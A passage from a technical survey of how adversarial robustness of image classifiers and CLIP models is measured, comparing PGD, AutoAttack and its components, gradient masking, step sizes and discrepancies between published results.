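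*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds the division into the loss. At every step, the attack divides the logits by the difference between the two highest, multiplies them by a factor t, and then computes the cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues choose t to make the gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error. In the example above, the best t is about 1.4, which amounts to dividing the logits by 85. On the model by Atzmon and colleagues, robust accuracy after 100 steps of PGD was 79.12% with the ordinary cross-entropy and 40.12% with the rescaled one, close to the 39.77% that Yu and colleagues list for AutoAttack.

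On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models in their L∞ comparison, the rescaling lowered robust accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.2 points. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop to rounding errors as well, but rescaling also changes how the gradient divides its weight among the wrong classes, which could also contribute. With the original logits in the example, the runner-up's exact weight is about 22,000 times that of the third class, but after division by 100 the two are nearly equal. The attack would therefore follow a different path even in exact arithmetic. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, and on a model with modest logits the change in weighting may well matter more than the rounding errors.

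The DLR loss avoids the scaling problem but has other weaknesses. Pintor and colleagues tested two defenses that can reject an input as suspicious. On one, APGD left a robust accuracy of 2% with cross-entropy and 20% with DLR. Far from its training images, this defended model gives all classes nearly equal scores, so the denominator of the DLR loss becomes tiny and the loss saturates. On the other defense, robust accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR, because the DLR attack could not evade rejection.

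Cross-entropy also did slightly better than DLR on all the randomized defenses in the 2020 tests. Maximizing cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the prediction has flipped, so the adversarial example is more likely to still fool the model on the next random draw.

### Models that mask their gradients

Large logits cause a mild form of gradient masking, which an attack can overcome by using a different loss function. The k-winners-take-all defense, published by Xiao and colleagues in 2020, is harder to attack. Each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can change which activations are kept, and this makes the logits jump. The gradient describes the model only in the tiny region where the same activations are kept, so it is little help in predicting the effect of a full attack step.

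The four components of AutoAttack gave very different results on this model, whose clean accuracy was 79.28%. At a budget of 0.031, targeted FAB caused no additional misclassifications, because its estimate of the distance to the decision boundary relies on the gradient. APGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% with cross-entropy and to 32.34% with the targeted DLR loss. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%.

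A gradient attack can still work if it smooths out the jumps. Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, kept the best point of each search and ran more iterations. On 100 images, robust accuracy was 67% under the original evaluation, 35% under APGD with cross-entropy, 28% under APGD with DLR and 9% under the repaired attack.

They also propose ways to detect such failures automatically. One is to run the attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. It should then always succeed, because it could turn the image into a picture of another class, so a failure points to a fault in the attack. Another is to perturb the image very slightly and measure how much the loss changes. On the k-winners-take-all model, the loss was unstable around all ten images they checked.

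The test without a budget also failed on some images for each of six published robust classifiers, and Pintor and colleagues call the evaluations of all six unreliable. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because they checked ten images per model, and an attack that gets stuck far outside the box may not have missed any adversarial examples inside it. For one of the six, the model by Carmon and colleagues, an attack with the rescaled loss of Yu and colleagues later gave a robust accuracy of 59.70%, almost the same as AutoAttack's 59.53%.

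### Attacks that break different images

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 model by Kim and Wang. The model correctly classified 35.41% of the test images under targeted FAB, 35.93% under targeted APGD, and 34.22% under all four attacks together. The test set has 10,000 images, so the other three attacks fooled the model on 119 images that targeted FAB had missed.

A much weaker attack can still succeed on images where the strongest attack fails. On the k-winners-take-all model, Square Attack, a random search, was by far the strongest component of AutoAttack. But the full suite lowered robust accuracy to 18.50%, about two points below Square Attack alone, because the gradient attacks found adversarial examples for 194 images on which Square Attack failed.

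For the model by Carmon and colleagues, by contrast, robust accuracy was 59.54% under targeted APGD alone and 59.53% under all four attacks combined. The other three attacks broke only one image that targeted APGD did not.

The strongest attack in AutoAttack also depends on the dataset. Targeted APGD most often gave the lowest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and Square Attack did so on MNIST. Targeted APGD was the most dependable overall. In the main comparison, it was never more than 12 percentage points behind the strongest attack on a model, whereas FAB was up to 59 points behind and APGD on cross-entropy up to 89. The 89-point gap occurred on a 2020 model by Pang and colleagues, where APGD on cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 89.48% and targeted APGD reduced it to 0%.

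### The 2020 evaluation of published defenses

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 deterministic models from recent defense papers. They obtained a lower robust accuracy than the published one for all but one. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack gave 52.84% and the original paper reported 52.81%. They had run a PGD variant with 200 iterations from each of 180 starts, which takes much more computation than AutoAttack.

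Twenty-five of the models were CIFAR-10 classifiers tested at a budget of 8/255. Their robust accuracy under AutoAttack was within six points of the published figure for 16 models and between 11 and 40 points lower for the other nine. Small reductions are expected when a stronger attack replaces a reasonable one, but the large reductions mean that the original attack had failed. A few points of the differences may have other causes, since some papers had tested only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some of the models.

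Failures of this size can reverse the ranking of two models. Zhang and Xu reported 68.7% robust accuracy for their model, and Carmon and colleagues reported 62.5% for theirs. AutoAttack lowered these figures to 36.45% and 59.53%, respectively.

| Evaluation at 8/255 | Carmon and colleagues | Zhang and Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 62.5% | 68.7% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 61.74% | 71.40% |
| Square Attack | 66.63% | 66.88% |
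| Targeted FAB | 60.12% | 38.99% |
| Targeted APGD, DLR | 59.54% | 37.54% |
| All four | 59.53% | 36.45% |

A researcher who ran only APGD on cross-entropy would have put Zhang and Xu's model almost ten points ahead, and one who ran only Square Attack would have judged the two models equally robust. Zhang and Xu's model was also less robust under AutoAttack than an adversarially trained network from 2018 by Mądry and colleagues, which had a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

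Several problems combined to inflate the measured robust accuracy of Zhang and Xu's model, and fixing only one would still have left it looking far more robust than it was. PGD on cross-entropy with a step of 0.8/255 left 71.69% of the images correctly classified. Increasing the step to 16/255 lowered this to 62.52%, and replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered it to 46.72%. APGD with nine target classes lowered it to 37.54%, and the other attacks in the suite lowered it by one more percentage point.

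Studies sometimes choose to use attacks weaker than AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes an image classifier well behaved, uses FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without robust training to an accuracy below 10% and so hardly distinguishes between them. FGSM and PGD separate these models more clearly, but they rank them by resistance to those two particular attacks. In two of the training set-ups, robustness improved under FGSM and PGD but stayed the same under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant.

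### Can a shorter suite do the same work?

The defenses whose failures were published in 2020 are now several years old, and a full run of AutoAttack takes a lot of computation. The 2025 ablation study *Less is more* therefore examined what each attack adds on four models, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255. Three are adversarially trained networks from 2021 to 2023, including the vision transformer XCiT-L12, and the fourth uses k-winners-take-all. The table shows the share of images broken after each attack and, in brackets, the average number of queries (forward or backward passes) per image.

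| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | + targeted APGD | + targeted FAB | + Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% (196) | 32.2% (1,440) | 32.2% (3,290) | 32.2% (6,683) |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% (186) | 41.4% (1,260) | 41.4% (2,859) | 41.4% (5,791) |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.0% (195) | 41.9% (1,261) | 42.0% (2,844) | 42.0% (5,746) |
| k-winners-take-all | 65.6% (142) | 76.7% (610) | 76.7% (1,210) | 86.3% (1,766) |

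On the first three models, the two APGD attacks used about 22% of the queries. FAB and Square Attack used the other 78% but broke only one more image out of 3,000. APGD with the cross-entropy loss would not have been enough alone, because targeted APGD lowered robust accuracy by another 1.9 to 3.6 points.

Switching random starts and gradient averaging on or off changed the result of the full suite on these models by at most 0.2 points. On the k-winners-take-all model, the same switches changed the result of the gradient attacks by up to 1.1 points.

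*Less is more* recommends running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full suite for cases where gradient masking is suspected. The 2020 results support the first recommendation. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models by Carmon and colleagues and by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 0.01 and 0.24 points lower, respectively, under the full suite than under targeted APGD. A sample of 1,000 images could easily miss differences that small, but few comparisons depend on them.

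On the fourth model, however, Square Attack raised the share of broken images from 76.7% to 86.3%, so a test with only the two APGD attacks would have overstated robust accuracy by almost ten points. This model was known to mask its gradients before the ablation. Nobody knows in advance whether a new defense does the same, and a large drop in robust accuracy under Square Attack is one of the main warning signs. According to Pintor and colleagues, the RobustBench leaderboard flags an evaluation as potentially flawed when Square Attack gives a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks, so a suite without Square Attack can't trigger that flag.

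A compromise is to run Square Attack on a random sample of the images. On the fourth model, it broke 96 of the 1,000 images after all the other attacks had failed. A random sample of 100 would include about ten of these on average, and the chance of it including none is less than one in 10,000. Detecting weaker masking than the fourth model's would require a larger sample. On the WideResNet, Square Attack uses about 3,400 queries per image, so running it on a tenth of the images would add only about 340 to the average of 1,440. Another safeguard that takes little compute is the set of checks by Pintor and colleagues, which test for unstable losses and missing gradients without running a black-box attack.

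Some researchers shorten the suite in other ways. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) keeps Square Attack and both APGD losses but drops FAB, cuts the attacks from 100 steps to 40 and uses a fixed quarter of the test images. Its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. It isn't clear how much of this small difference is due to the weaker attacks, because with 2,500 images, sampling alone can shift a robust accuracy of 60% by nearly a point, and using the same images for every model shifts all the accuracies in a similar direction.

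Other researchers try to replace AutoAttack's suite with a single stronger attack. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes an attack on the margin between class probabilities, rather than between logits, to make tests on a million images feasible. Yu and colleagues rescale the cross-entropy loss for a similar purpose. With 100 iterations, their attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 of their 15 CIFAR-10 models at about 8/255.

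On the remaining model, trained with a method called MMA, the single attack left a robust accuracy of 47.05%, while AutoAttack left 39.76%. The gap is probably because the single attack had no target classes. In the 2020 tests of another MMA-trained model, untargeted APGD on the DLR loss left 50.26%, and the targeted version left 41.74%. A researcher could not have told from the model's clean accuracy or the single attack's result that the 47.05% figure was about seven points too high.

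## Is a strong attack suite still needed at 2/255?

Plain PGD is not always reliable at 2/255, even though an attack has less room to go wrong there than at 8/255. On many adversarially trained models, it comes within two points of AutoAttack, but on others it overstates robust accuracy by about ten points. The PGD result alone isn't enough to tell which kind of model is being tested.

### The case for a simple attack

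In the linear example, the label flips once the perturbation reaches m/g, which is the image's boundary distance. A perfect attack breaks every image with a boundary distance of at most ε. A weaker attack that lowers the margin by only 90% of the possible amount misses the images between 0.9ε and ε. That band is 0.8/255 wide at a budget of 8/255 but only 0.2/255 wide at 2/255. The loss is also closer to linear inside a smaller box, so the same attack should achieve a larger share of the possible margin reduction at 2/255.

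A band a quarter as wide doesn't necessarily hold a quarter as many images, because models built for small budgets tend to have small boundary distances. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP with TeCoA at 1/255 and attacked it with 20-step PGD. Averaged over 15 datasets, accuracy was 52.62% on clean images, 38.91% at 1/255 and 25.43% at 2/255. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points between 1/255 and 2/255, so a band 0.2/255 wide holds about 2.7% of the images. The CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues lost 41.5 points over 8/255, or 5.2 points per 1/255. At that average rate, its band of 0.8/255 holds about 4.2% of the images, roughly one and a half times as many as the narrower band.

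The argument also assumes that the attack achieves most of the possible effect. An attack that achieves only half of it at 2/255 does no better than a perfect attack at 1/255. On the TeCoA model, the measured robust accuracy would then be about 39% instead of 25%.

The assumption fails when gradients are masked. If the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, PGD stays at its starting point and has no effect. The band it misses then runs from 0 to ε and contains every image the attack was supposed to break. The rounding depends on the size of the logits, so a smaller perturbation budget doesn't bring the gradient back.

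### Smaller budgets in the 2020 tests

Croce and Hein tested most of their CIFAR-10 models at about 8/255, but four of the models in their 2020 study had smaller budgets.

| Model | Budget | Original paper | Croce and Hein | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, 2019 | 0.02 (5.1/255) | 34.0% | 1.02% | 33.0 points |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 72.6% | 47.97% | 24.6 points |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | 33.38% | 27.6% | 5.8 points |
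| Song and colleagues | 4/255 | 58.1% | 56.51% | 1.6 points |

The last two differences are about the size the band argument allows for. Both models are adversarially trained, and an attack that stops somewhat short of the worst case would produce errors of this size.

The first two differences are far too large for that. On the model by Pang and colleagues, the stronger attacks broke 97% of the images that the original evaluation had counted as robust. JEM-10 is a randomized model that adjusts each image in ten steps before classifying it, which makes its gradients harder to use. At 8/255, too, robust accuracy fell slightly for some models and sharply for others, so halving the budget did not prevent failed evaluations. Four models are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, and none of the four budgets was as small as 2/255.

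### PGD and AutoAttack on the same CLIP models

Recent work on CLIP fills that gap, because several papers report both attacks for the same models at budgets of 1/255 to 4/255. Dong and colleagues trained each model at the budget used to test it. Besides TeCoA and FARE, they included PMG-AFT, a method from *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) that adds terms to TeCoA's loss to keep the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP.

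The table shows how many percentage points higher robust accuracy was under PGD than under AutoAttack. The figure in brackets is PGD's drop from clean accuracy as a percentage of AutoAttack's drop. If boundary distances are spread evenly, this percentage corresponds to the 90% in the band argument.

| Budget | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.3 (91%) | 1.6 (92%) | 0.8 (97%) |
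| 2/255 | 1.5 (94%) | 1.7 (93%) | 1.4 (94%) |
| 3/255 | 1.7 (93%) | 4.4 (82%) | 4.0 (84%) |
| 4/255 | 1.8 (93%) | 3.7 (85%) | 3.1 (87%) |

These results are the best evidence for the band argument. At 1/255 and 2/255, PGD had more than 90% of AutoAttack's effect on all three models. At the two larger budgets, it fell well below 90% on two of them. Both attacks also ranked the three methods in the same order at 2/255, with PMG-AFT first and TeCoA last.

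The differences also depend on the encoder and on which parameters are trained. The models above use CLIP's ViT-B image encoder. With the larger ViT-L encoder, the differences for the same three methods at 1/255 were 3.6 to 4.7 points, about as large as those with ViT-B at 3/255 and 4/255. On ViT-L, PMG-AFT scored slightly above FARE under PGD but below it under AutoAttack. When Dong and colleagues trained only a set of extra input tokens and kept the encoder's weights fixed, the differences at 2/255 were around three points.

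The results in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* are much less reassuring. The paper proposes a fine-tuning method, UCAT, and compares it with TeCoA, FARE, PMG-AFT and two methods that use the text descriptions to guide the model's attention, TGA-ZSR and Comp-TGA. All models were fine-tuned on TinyImageNet. The evaluation includes PGD with 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss and a version called CW, which uses the loss Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2017, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. The table shows average robust accuracy over 16 datasets, again with equal training and evaluation budgets.

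| Method | PGD, 1/255 | CW, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | PGD, 2/255 | CW, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 29.86% | 29.25% | 28.74% | 20.73% | 19.96% | 19.48% |
| FARE | 12.81% | 12.64% | 2.33% | 13.14% | 12.13% | 12.04% |
| PMG-AFT | 31.63% | 22.25% | 17.88% | 11.86% | 4.47% | 2.06% |
| TGA-ZSR | 31.55% | 31.28% | 30.52% | 20.02% | 19.86% | 12.30% |
| Comp-TGA | 31.40% | 31.16% | 26.24% | 18.84% | 18.21% | 11.87% |
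| UCAT | 32.20% | 31.41% | 30.58% | 22.45% | 21.50% | 20.67% |

For TeCoA and UCAT, robust accuracy under PGD was never more than two points higher than under AutoAttack. For PMG-AFT, it was 13.8 points higher at 1/255 and 9.8 points higher at 2/255. At 1/255, PMG-AFT ranked second of the six methods under PGD but fifth under AutoAttack. At 2/255, TGA-ZSR was less than one point behind TeCoA under PGD but seven points behind under AutoAttack.

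FARE is the clearest exception to the idea that PGD alone is more reliable at smaller budgets. The difference between PGD and AutoAttack was 10.5 points at 1/255 and only 1.1 points at 2/255. The two FARE models were also trained differently, the first on images from two PGD steps and the second on images from ten. Training can evidently matter more than the size of the test budget.

When the model is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes but that of the CW loss doesn't. The CW column shows that, for PMG-AFT, changing the loss closed most of the gap to AutoAttack, 9.4 of 13.8 points at 1/255 and 7.4 of 9.8 points at 2/255. This would fit a cross-entropy gradient distorted by large logits. With CLIP's temperature of about 0.01, a lead of only 0.17 in cosine similarity is enough to start the rounding.

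For FARE at 1/255 and for TGA-ZSR and Comp-TGA at 2/255, changing the loss made almost no difference, but AutoAttack still lowered robust accuracy by another 6 to 10 points, probably because of a weakness in how PGD searches. The CW loss also isn't a complete substitute for DLR. In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, CW gave robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR on the same model, and never more than 5 points lower.

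The results for PCAM, one of the 16 datasets, need a caveat because AutoAttack can't run on it unmodified. PCAM is a set of microscope images with only two classes, too few for the DLR loss. At 1/255, FARE fell from 48.97% under PGD to 5.15% under AutoAttack on PCAM, and PMG-AFT fell from 55.52% to 7.41%. Without PCAM, the average differences shrink to 8.3 and 11.5 points, still far too large to fit the band argument.

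### Two attacks instead of four

The "AutoAttack" in these results is the rand version, which runs only the two untargeted APGD attacks. Its gradient averaging makes no difference on a deterministic model. *AGFT* (2026), another paper on fine-tuning CLIP, also reduces AutoAttack to these two attacks, as do Cui and colleagues.

The reduced suite exposed the weak models without FAB or Square Attack. But it also leaves out targeted APGD, the most dependable component in the 2020 tests. With hundreds of class descriptions, an untargeted attack can easily miss the easiest one to reach. PMG-AFT's robust accuracy of 2.06% can't fall much further, but the standard version of AutoAttack might well lower UCAT's 20.67%.

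Running other reputedly strong attacks is no substitute for AutoAttack. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* also tested its 2/255 models with two other automated attacks, Composite Adversarial Attacks (CAA, 2021) and Adaptive Auto Attack (A³, 2022), and describes both as strong. PMG-AFT's robust accuracy was 11.54% under CAA and 11.83% under A³, close to its accuracy under PGD and more than nine points above its accuracy under AutoAttack. For all six fine-tuned models, accuracy under A³ was within 0.4 points of accuracy under PGD.

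The A³ results for the original CLIP raise a further doubt. CLIP's accuracy averages 5.58% under A³ at 2/255, although PGD had brought it close to zero. Elsewhere, the paper lists the same 16 accuracies, to the second decimal, as CLIP's results under AutoAttack at 1/255, so at least one of the two sets must be mislabelled. The A³ results for the fine-tuned models don't have this problem, so the comparison with PGD may still be sound, but it would be unwise to draw conclusions about A³ itself.

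A second set of experiments in the paper uses MS-COCO, whose photographs each show several objects. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a model ranks the objects present in a photograph above those that are absent. The models had a training budget of 1/255. One attack used the CW loss, and another, which the paper calls stronger, ran PGD on the losses of all labels jointly. At 2/255, the joint attack left the score 8 to 18 points higher than the CW attack did on all seven models, including the original CLIP.

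On MS-COCO, the TeCoA model scored higher under joint PGD at 2/255 (42.10%) than at 1/255 (38.90%). A worst-case score can't rise with the budget, so unless the figures are misprinted, the attack at 2/255 missed perturbations that the attack at 1/255 had found. Anyone who tests a model at several budgets can check for this without running a second attack.

### Why do two papers disagree about PMG-AFT?

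At 2/255, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* reports a robust accuracy of 2.06% for PMG-AFT under AutoAttack, while Dong and colleagues report 27.66%. Perturbation budgets can't explain the difference, because both papers used 2/255 for training and evaluation.

The attack version is unlikely to explain the gap. The lower figure comes from the reduced suite, which should, if anything, break fewer images than the standard one. Dong and colleagues don't state which version they used, but even the weakest contains the same two APGD attacks. Most of the gap, 17.5 of the 25.6 points, is also present under PGD without AutoAttack, where the robust accuracies were 11.86% and 29.38%. PGD took 100 steps in the first case and 20 in the second, but extra steps make far less difference than that on ordinary adversarially trained models.

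The remaining difference is in the models' training data. Dong and colleagues used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, while *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* used TinyImageNet, which has 200. It also repeats part of its comparison with models trained on ImageNet. At 1/255, its FARE model trained on TinyImageNet had 2.33% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while the one trained on ImageNet had at least 36.73% under both attacks, with less than a point between them. The ImageNet figure is close to the 37.18% that Dong and colleagues report for their own FARE model, so the two groups' results agree when they train on the same data.

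The paper has no ImageNet version of PMG-AFT, and for that method the dataset is probably not the whole explanation. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) also tested a PMG-AFT model trained on TinyImageNet at 1/255 and reported an average clean accuracy of 42.30%, compared with 53.72% for the corresponding model in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*. The two averages may not cover the same 16 datasets, but an 11-point difference suggests that the training runs had quite different results. In the original PMG-AFT paper, the method also stayed ahead of TeCoA under standard AutoAttack at 1/255, but in the later comparison it was almost 11 points behind.

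Other details suggest that the weak PMG-AFT models had barely adapted to the attacks they were trained on. Moving from the light training at 1/255 to ten PGD steps at 2/255 lowered TeCoA's average clean accuracy by 7.1 points but PMG-AFT's by only 0.4. On TinyImageNet, which both were fine-tuned on, the light training raised CLIP's clean accuracy from 57.96% to 71.24% with TeCoA but lowered it to 48.60% with PMG-AFT. The terms in PMG-AFT's loss that keep the model close to the original CLIP may have outweighed the rest.

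A poorly chosen learning rate wouldn't produce a collapse by itself, at least within the range *AGFT* tested. *AGFT* retrained PMG-AFT with five learning rates, the largest ten times the smallest. Clean accuracy ranged from 53.87% to 59.77%, but robust accuracy changed by only 1.2 points. Whatever the cause, the 2.06% describes one set of weights and is weak evidence about PMG-AFT as a method.

The result is still useful as evidence about attacks, because developers need a test that reveals when a training run has gone wrong. Under PGD at 2/255, this model's robust accuracy was 11.86%, which is low but not alarming next to FARE's 13.14%. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, its robust accuracy was 55.79% under PGD, the second-highest of the six methods, but only 7.58% under AutoAttack.

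### A step as long as the budget

Many CLIP evaluations run PGD with a step size of 1/255. That step is fairly short at a budget of 8/255, but at 1/255 it equals the whole budget. If the search starts at the clean image, each pixel value can then take only three values: the original, 1/255 above it or 1/255 below it. At a budget of 2/255, it can take five.

Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel value has moved by +0.4/255. The gradient at the clean image points up, so PGD with a step of 1/255 moves the value to +1/255. The gradient there points down, so PGD moves the value back to 0. It can continue like this for all 100 steps without getting closer to the maximum. With a step of 0.25/255, it would alternate between +0.25/255 and +0.5/255, near the maximum.

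A random start gives only limited help. If a value starts at +0.3/255, a step down takes it to −0.7/255, which is a new position. But once a step carries it past a face of the box, the projection puts it exactly on that face, and from there it can reach only the original three positions. Dong and colleagues start from the clean image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, or about 0.26/255. With a step of 1/255, most values would then reach a face within a step or two.

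The three positions still allow a vast number of images, because a 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 values. They also suit a nearly linear loss, because the worst perturbation then has every value at a face of the box, and PGD gets there in one step. This may be why PGD worked so well on TeCoA in the results above, despite its step size. The long step makes PGD less effective on models whose loss curves within the box.

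Croce and Hein compared fixed step sizes in 2020, and ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. That step would be 0.25/255 at a budget of 1/255 and 0.5/255 at 2/255. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, the same as the largest fixed step they compared. After eight halvings at a budget of 1/255, its step is less than 0.01/255.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025) evaluate with 100-step PGD, using a step size equal to the budget, 1/255. They report that their method beats both PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack, but they claim to beat only PMG-AFT under PGD and CW. Whether the method is the best of the three therefore depends on the attack, even at 1/255.

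*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* uses a step of 1/255 for both of its budgets. The step size is therefore a plausible cause of the large differences for FARE at 1/255 and TGA-ZSR at 2/255, where changing the loss hardly helped. Confirming this would require rerunning PGD on the same models with a shorter step and nothing else changed, which would take little compute because it needs no new training.

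Coarse steps have one legitimate use, which is measuring resistance to altered image files. If the original image consists of whole 8-bit values, every image on the grid can be saved as an ordinary 8-bit file. AutoAttack's perturbations usually contain fractions of a step, and rounding them may undo the attack. But robust accuracy, as usually defined, covers every perturbation within the budget, including fractional ones.

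The number of steps also matters, most visibly on CLIP without any defense. The original PMG-AFT paper reports an average accuracy of 17.38% under ten PGD steps at 1/255, but only 1.74% under the standard version of AutoAttack. Dong and colleagues measured 7.21% with 20 steps, and *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* reports 3.46% with 100. The three papers use different datasets and code, so the steps may not account for all of the decline. Still, undefended CLIP looks ten times as robust under ten steps as it does under AutoAttack, so any defense compared with that ten-step baseline appears to improve on a model that already had some robustness.

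### Targeted attacks on LLaVA

The attacks discussed so far only have to change a class label. Schlarmann and colleagues also attacked LLaVA at 2/255 to make it produce text chosen by the attacker. They report in the appendix to *Robust CLIP* that these attacks needed 10,000 iterations and did much worse with 500.

Five hundred iterations would be plenty for an image classifier, since AutoAttack uses only 100 per APGD run. But a targeted attack on LLaVA is harder, because it has to make the model choose the intended word at every position in the text, while an attack on a classifier only needs any wrong class to score higher than the correct one. The small budget adds to the difficulty because fewer perturbations within it produce the target text. An evaluation that stopped at 500 iterations would have attributed the attack's failure to the small budget or the defense, when the attack had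 only been stopped too soon.

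## When does AutoAttack itself overestimate robustness?

AutoAttack can overstate robust accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. The largest errors occur when a defense has both misleading gradients and randomized outputs, or when researchers run AutoAttack on a different system from the one they want to test. Testing the wrong system is common in recent work on CLIP. Many defenses alter an image or its embedding at test time, but researchers often test them on adversarial images made for CLIP without the defense.

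Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, because it needs no tuning and takes about as much computation as the evaluations it was meant to improve on. They did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. They combined four attacks partly because one or more failed badly on some classifiers but at least one always worked well, a result that isn't guaranteed to hold for new defenses.

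### A random search that stops too early

AutoAttack greatly overestimates the robustness of the k-winners-take-all defense, where gradients are of little use. Square Attack left a robust accuracy of 20.44%, and the full suite left 18.50%. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack for 10,000 queries from each of ten starting points, instead of 5,000 queries from one, robust accuracy fell to 8.0%. They used 500 images for this longer test, but the standard error for a sample of that size is less than two points, too small to explain a drop of twelve points.

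Unlike the standard test, the longer one makes ten attempts on each image and runs each attempt long enough to reach the two smallest square sizes, which AutoAttack never uses. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered more. The gradient attack that Pintor and colleagues repaired for this defense reduced robust accuracy to 9% on 100 images, so two very different methods indicate that the true robust accuracy is less than half of AutoAttack's figure.

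The longer test uses 100,000 queries instead of 5,000 on each image that survives it. The extra queries would probably be wasted on ordinary adversarially trained models, where Square Attack breaks almost no images that targeted APGD has missed. They are worthwhile when Square Attack noticeably lowers robust accuracy with the standard 5,000 queries, because the search may not have finished by then.

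### A denoiser that misleads the gradient attacks

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes models that resist most of the attacks in AutoAttack but have almost no robustness. Each model is an ordinary trained classifier, the backbone, with a small denoising network in front of it. The denoiser has a skip connection that adds the input image to the output of the convolutional layers, so the denoiser can pass an image through almost unchanged.

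The adversarial training is extremely light. It updates only the denoiser, with a learning rate of around one millionth, for at most one pass through the training data, whereas conventional adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes dozens. The combined model keeps the clean accuracy of its backbone. Its gradients are misleading even though every part of it is differentiable, with none of the rounding or image compression that usually causes gradient masking. The training had this effect on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with several types of backbone. The paper rules out numerical faults but does not fully explain why the training causes the masking.

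The table shows accuracies on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, for models with a ResNet-18 backbone and a clean accuracy of about 91%.

| Model | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | Attack that bypasses the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone with denoiser | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice among three such models | 89% | 70% (with Square Attack) | 74% | 3% |

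The attack in the last column relies on the denoiser barely changing the image. It replaces the misleading gradient of the combined model with the gradient of the backbone alone, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Ten PGD steps from each of five starts were enough to make the combined model misclassify nearly every image.

For the single model, AutoAttack's estimate is still almost correct, because Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks fail. But Square Attack is sometimes less effective. On 200 ImageNet images at 4/255, a vision transformer with a denoiser had 21% accuracy under Square Attack and 0% under the attack that bypasses the denoiser.

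The defended system in the second row adds randomness by picking one of three models at random for every prediction and every gradient. Square Attack keeps a change if the margin shrinks, but here the margin can also shrink because a different model was picked. Randomness is enough to weaken the attack even without denoisers. On a random choice among three plain ResNet-18 classifiers, Square Attack left 76% accuracy, while ordinary PGD left 2%.

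Randomness alone doesn't defeat AutoAttack's gradient attacks, even across different models. The paper tested a random choice among three architectures, all adversarially trained at 2/255 and without denoisers. Under PGD, the ensemble's accuracy was 64%, although its members averaged 30% when attacked separately. AutoAttack, which averages the gradient over 20 draws, reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 29%. A defense therefore needs both masking and randomness to evade the whole suite.

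Adversarially training the backbones raises the accuracy under AutoAttack further. It also adds some real robustness, so the overestimate ranges from 35 to 73 points, depending on the training budget. The next table shows the robust accuracy of random ensembles with denoisers, again at 8/255. The last column comes from a transfer attack, which generates adversarial images using the backbones and then tests the complete system on them.

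| Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

AutoAttack ranks the three ensembles in the reverse order of their actual robustness, so it gives the highest score to the least robust one, which was trained at 2/255. That ensemble's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 90.8%, almost 20 points above the 71.1% that the paper lists as the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench.

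These ensembles are an artificial example, but some models are random by accident. Many networks contain dropout layers, which switch off random units during training. If a researcher forgets to switch the model to evaluation mode, dropout stays active during the attack, and the model behaves much like a random ensemble.

### Attacks designed for one defense

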